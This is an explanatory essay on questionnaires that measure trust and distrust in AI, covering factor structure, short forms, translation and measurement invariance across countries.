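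Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against combining all 12 items into one score. McGrath and colleagues do combine them, arguing that the high alpha of the whole scale suggests that the items measure a similar construct. However, they report no one-factor CFA, which would show how well a single dimension fits.

But a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures a single dimension. In the video experiment, where a one-factor model fitted badly, alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, and the two scores correlated at −0.70. Based on these figures, alpha for all 12 items together would be about 0.94, which is also what McGrath and colleagues found in both of their studies.

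McGrath and colleagues also mention that both factors may belong to a broader trust factor. Comparing model fit can't test this, because with only two factors, a model that adds a broader factor predicts the same correlations as one that lets the two factors correlate.

Neither validation shows whether replacing "system" with "AI" matters. Everyone in the video experiment saw "AI", so there was no comparison group that saw "system". The existing evidence supports using the reworded scale for chatbots and automated vehicles, but it doesn't show that the new scores are comparable with two decades of scores from the "system" wording.

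### One attitude or two

Scharowski and colleagues argue that distrust is more than a lack of trust. They build on work by the organisational researcher Roy Lewicki and his colleagues, who held that a person can have a lot of both or little of either. Someone who lets a chatbot write poems but checks every scientific reference it gives would have high trust and high distrust. Someone using a chatbot for the first time may have no grounds for either.

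These two people can get the same combined score. Suppose the newcomer averages 2 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items, while the poetry lover averages 5 and 6.2. After the distrust ratings are reversed, both have a combined score of 3.67.

The example is weaker evidence of two attitudes, though, because the poetry lover trusts the chatbot with one task and distrusts it with another. If the questionnaire asked about each task separately, a single dimension might describe her answers well.

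Scharowski and colleagues also point to the correlation of −0.70, which is much weaker than the −0.95 and −0.96 that Jian and colleagues reported. But the older figures probably describe how words relate to each other rather than attitudes towards a system, since Jian and colleagues built the scale from clusters of words that people linked to trust. "Deceptive" and "honest" can be opposite in meaning even if people have mixed feelings about a machine.

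The correlation of −0.70 also combines ratings of good and bad systems. Bad systems lowered trust and raised distrust, so combining the ratings makes trust and distrust look more like opposites. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the correlation was only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

The last piece of evidence is how the scores related to people's feelings while watching, which Scharowski and colleagues measured with a separate questionnaire:

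| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Negative feelings | −0.32 | 0.46 |

Trust is more closely related to positive feelings and distrust to negative ones, so distrust doesn't seem to be simply trust reversed. If it were, the two correlations in each row should be about equal in size, with opposite signs.

However, the wording of the items could have produced the same pattern. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that negative wording has created misleading factors in questionnaires about usability and website design, but reply that there are theoretical reasons to expect two constructs for trust. Those reasons justify looking for two constructs, but they don't rule out wording as the explanation.

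Some people also tend to choose high numbers for any item. This habit would raise all four correlations in the table, because a high number means a high score on all four measures. If it added 0.12 to both correlations in the first row, they would be 0.29 and −0.29 without it. If it added 0.07 to both correlations in the second row, they would be −0.39 and 0.39 without it. Each row would then have equal and opposite correlations, exactly as expected from a single dimension.

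The same habit could explain the correlation between trust and distrust. Suppose there is only one attitude, and the habit accounts for 10% of the variance in each score. Given the published alphas, the attitude then accounts for 84% of the variance in trust scores and 78% in distrust scores. The expected correlation is

−√(0.84 × 0.78) + 0.10 = −0.71

The same assumptions predict a correlation of about −0.48 among people who watched the same video, close to the −0.46 above. So one attitude plus a modest answering habit would explain the published correlations about as well as two attitudes would. The experiment could not separate these two explanations because, across its four videos, average distrust was higher where average trust was lower, by almost the same amount.

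Whether distrust is separate from trust or just trust with negative wording affects how researchers should score the scale. With separate scores, someone who habitually answers one point too high gets an extra point on both trust and distrust. On the combined score, the seven trust items go up and the five reversed items go down, so the error is only 2/12, or 0.17 points. The combined score is therefore better if distrust is just trust with negative wording. For now, publishing both separate scores is safer, because readers can combine them but can't split a total.

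A better test would vary the content and the wording of the items independently:

| Content | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | "The AI's advice will help me." | "The AI's advice will be useless to me." |
| Harm | "The AI's advice is safe to follow." | "The AI's advice will harm me." |

With three or four items in each cell, a factor analysis could show why the items correlate. The items in each row should form a factor if people have separate attitudes about benefit and harm, while the items in each column should form one if the wording creates the factors. Both effects may be present, in which case the analysis could estimate the size of each. Researchers should shuffle the items, because the original Jian form lists all the distrust items first, which puts items with the same kind of wording next to each other.

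The respondents should rate two apps, one whose advice is harmless but too vague to be useful, and one that is usually very helpful but occasionally dangerous. If trust and distrust are separate, the vague app should get low scores for both and the dangerous one fairly high scores for both. If they are opposites, the lower an app scores on trust, the higher it should score on distrust. Observing behaviour would also help, because distrust should predict protective acts, such as checking the advice with a doctor, better than low trust does.

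### What a three-item form gives up

The Jian scale's twelve questions are too many for measuring trust every few minutes during a task, so McGrath and colleagues made a short form, the S-TIAS, from three of its items. These are about feeling confident in the AI assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it.

They chose these items by comparing four statistics for each application in both studies. The statistics were each item's correlation with the rest of the scale, its correlation with the intention to use the system, and what happened to alpha and to the average correlation between items when they left the item out. Two of the four are enough to show the pattern:

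| Item, in short | Correlation with the rest of the scale | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Can trust (kept) | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Confident (kept) | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Reliable (kept) | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.92 |
| Dependable | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Has integrity | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| Underhanded | 0.46 to 0.76 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Familiar | 0.33 to 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.42 |

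Dropping "familiar" makes sense, since people can be familiar with a system they don't trust. But the method also favours items that resemble the majority. Seven of the 12 items are about trust, so trust items tend to correlate best with the rest of the scale. The short form has no items about distrust or integrity. McGrath and colleagues took the absence of integrity items as a sign that people judge AI mainly by its performance. The selection method could equally explain their absence, since it would tend to remove any topic that only a few items cover.

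They then tested the short form in two studies, with 182 and 180 new participants. Each participant read about a good or a bad virtual assistant and filled in either the long or the short form. The bad assistant was incompetent in one study, and in the other it put sponsored phone plans first without saying so.

| Assistant and form | Mean for bad version | Mean for good version | Difference in standard deviations |
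|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance, 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity, 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity, 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form distinguished good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the long form. It even detected the hidden sponsorship, although none of its items is about honesty. It is therefore a good choice for tracking changes in trust during a task.

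The short form doesn't show why trust is low, however. The incompetent assistant averaged 2.66 and the one with hidden sponsorship 2.92, so a designer with only these scores wouldn't know whether to improve the recommendations or label the advertisements. The long form's total score doesn't show the reason either, but its separate items on deception and reliability might.

Scores from the two forms are also not interchangeable. The same incompetent assistant averaged 3.45 on the long form and 2.66 on the short one. If a company switched from the long form to the short one halfway through a year, its trust score for a poor product could fall by about 0.8 points even if nothing else had changed.

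The three items have an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them. With correlations that high, the second and third items add very little precision. McGrath and colleagues plan to test a single question, which makes sense if they only need a quick overall rating.

Since nobody answered both forms, their studies can't show whether the forms rank people in the same order. Kopka and colleagues report that the four-item version of TAIGHA correlates with the full ten-item scale at 0.96, but the same four answers count towards both scores. If ten items correlate equally with one another and have an alpha of 0.95, any four of them will correlate with the total at 0.96. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence that these were the right four to keep. A better argument for the choice is that Kopka and colleagues kept two trust items and two distrust items,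 so the short form still covers both.

The same approach would suit the Larasati scale. Keeping one item from each of the eight dimensions should give a total score with an alpha of about 0.90, compared with 0.948 for all 16 items. Researchers should choose the more clearly worded item in each pair, because choosing the eight items with the best statistics overall could remove whole dimensions. They would have to give up the separate dimension scores, because each would depend on a single answer.

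### Translating the words

Translation usually starts with two people who translate the items independently and then agree on one version. Another translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates this version back into the original language. The researchers compare the result with the original and discuss any differences. This procedure, called forward and back translation, catches errors such as a missing "not". Laypeople then explain the translated items in interviews, as they did for the original, and the researchers repeat the survey and the factor analysis.

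A back translation can match the original even if the translated items work badly. In Spanish, the three S-TIAS items could become "Confío en el asistente," "El asistente es confiable" and "Puedo confiar en el asistente," all built on the verb *confiar*. A good translator might turn these back into the original "I am confident in the assistant," "The assistant is reliable" and "I can trust the assistant," but Spanish respondents would see nearly the same word three times. Their answers would probably agree even more closely than answers to the English items, which would raise alpha even though the translation had made the items more repetitive.

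Translating an item's meaning is often better than translating it word for word. The item about reliability could become a sentence about how rarely the assistant makes mistakes. Translating that sentence back will not produce the word "reliable", so the researchers have to judge the differences between the original and the back-translation rather than simply try to remove them.

After translating a scale, researchers also need new evidence that its scores relate to other measures as expected. *GAAIS-J*, the Japanese version of a scale of general attitudes towards AI, provides some. Scores for positive attitudes correlated at 0.617 with a measure of trust in AI and at 0.313 with how often people used generative AI. Scores for negative attitudes correlated at −0.367 with distrust, which makes sense if the negative items are reversed so that high scores mean a less negative attitude. Anyone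 who adapts a scale should state what a high score means on each measure.

The comparison is weakened by its trust measure, a Japanese scale whose two parts had alphas of only 0.73 and 0.72 and whose developer had called for further validation. This problem is common in translation work because, in a language with few tested scales, researchers often have to validate a new translation against measures that are no better established.

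The Larasati scale very probably has a Russian version already. Lai and colleagues list a 2026 paper by Rafikova and Voronin, whose title describes a Russian adaptation of the "Human-AI Trust Measurement Instrument" for generative AI chatbots. Its eight dimensions match Larasati's one for one: understandability, competence, reliability, helpfulness, attachment, autonomy, faith and institutional credibility. Rafikova and Voronin had also adapted a questionnaire on how easy chatbots are to use, which they judged reliable for Russian speakers in *Evaluating Chatbot usability* (2025).

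Lai and colleagues list the eight dimensions but don't report how well they fitted the Russian answers. The list shows what the items are supposed to measure, but respondents may still treat several dimensions as one. This matters most for reliability and helpfulness, which were almost impossible to tell apart in the English data. If they also overlap in Russian ratings of chatbots, the most likely cause is the items or the concepts. If they separate, it could be because the wording improved, because people know chatbots better than an app in a video, or because the respondents differ.

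The adaptation changed the language, the system and the population together, so a comparison with the English results can't show which change caused any difference. A survey of Russian speakers about the medical apps and another of English speakers about a chatbot would help.

### When equal trust gives unequal scores

A translated scale can work well in each country and still give misleading comparisons between them. To compare groups, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to trust in the same way in every group. They test it in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

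| Step | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items belong to which dimension | Only the general structure |
| Metric invariance | Also the loadings | How strongly trust relates to other things |
| Scalar invariance | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Researchers first fit the same model in both groups and let all its parameters differ between them. Then they force the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts. If the fit becomes clearly worse at either of these steps, the items work differently in the two groups with respect to the parameters made equal at that step. A common rule is to accept a step if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than 0.01.

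A scale's structure can differ between groups when one group lacks the experience the items assume, as with the people in the TILLMI survey who had never used a language model.

When an item's loading differs between groups, comparisons of how much trust changed in each group are distorted. Suppose a new explanation raises trust in an app by one point in both groups. If an item has a loading of 1 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, its rating rises by one point in the first and by 0.6 in the second. Researchers comparing these ratings would wrongly conclude that the explanation worked better in the first group.

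Unequal intercepts create false differences between averages. Imagine that British and Russian patients trust an app's technical competence equally. Both groups give the item about accurate results an average of 5. The other item is about "appropriate methods", and the Russian translation uses a word that means "permitted by the rules". Many Russian patients are unsure about the rules, so they rate this item one point lower:

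| | Accurate results | Appropriate methods | Score for technical competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British patients | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Russian patients | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

With 300 patients in each country and a standard deviation of 1.3, the half-point difference is almost five times its standard error. A newspaper could report that Russians trust medical AI less, and a larger survey would make the false result look more certain. The test of intercepts would detect the problem, because the gap between the two items is zero in one country and one point in the other.

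But with two items per dimension, the test can examine only that gap. If the translation lowered both items by one point, the gap would be zero in both countries. The items would pass, and the researchers would report a false one-point difference between the countries. This could easily happen with the institutional credibility items, since both mention a reputable institution. If the translated word for "institution" makes people think of slow government offices, both ratings will fall.

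Dimensions with more items make the test stronger and faults easier to repair. If the intercept of one item out of five differs between groups, researchers can allow for that difference and compare the groups on the other four. When a dimension has only two items and one fails, the data can't show whether the remaining item is sound.

Few trust scales have enough evidence of measurement invariance. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* reports it for an eight-item scale about language models, but the 752 respondents were all users in the UK, with an average age of 29, so the result doesn't support comparing them with older patients or people in another country. Lai and colleagues leave invariance to future research, and they excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI, so their scale would need new tests before a hospital gave it to all its patients.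 *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* used surveys in China and the United States to build HAITS and compares patterns of trust across the two cultures. Any claim that people in one country trust AI more than people in the other requires equal intercepts across the two countries.

The same tests apply to comparisons within a country, such as between people who have and have not had cancer, or between ratings of a medical app and a satnav. They also apply to repeated surveys. After a course on AI, people may understand "reliable" differently, so their scores could change even if their trust has not.

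Tests of invariance cannot detect a shift that affects every item equally, so researchers also need a comparison from outside the scale. They could show both groups the same two short videos, one of a plainly good app and one of a plainly bad app, and ask them to rate each app. If Russian patients rate both apps a point lower than British patients do, a one-point gap in the ratings of their own apps could plausibly come from a general difference in how the two groups answer the items. Observing how often each group follows the same advice would help to distinguish this from a real difference in trust.
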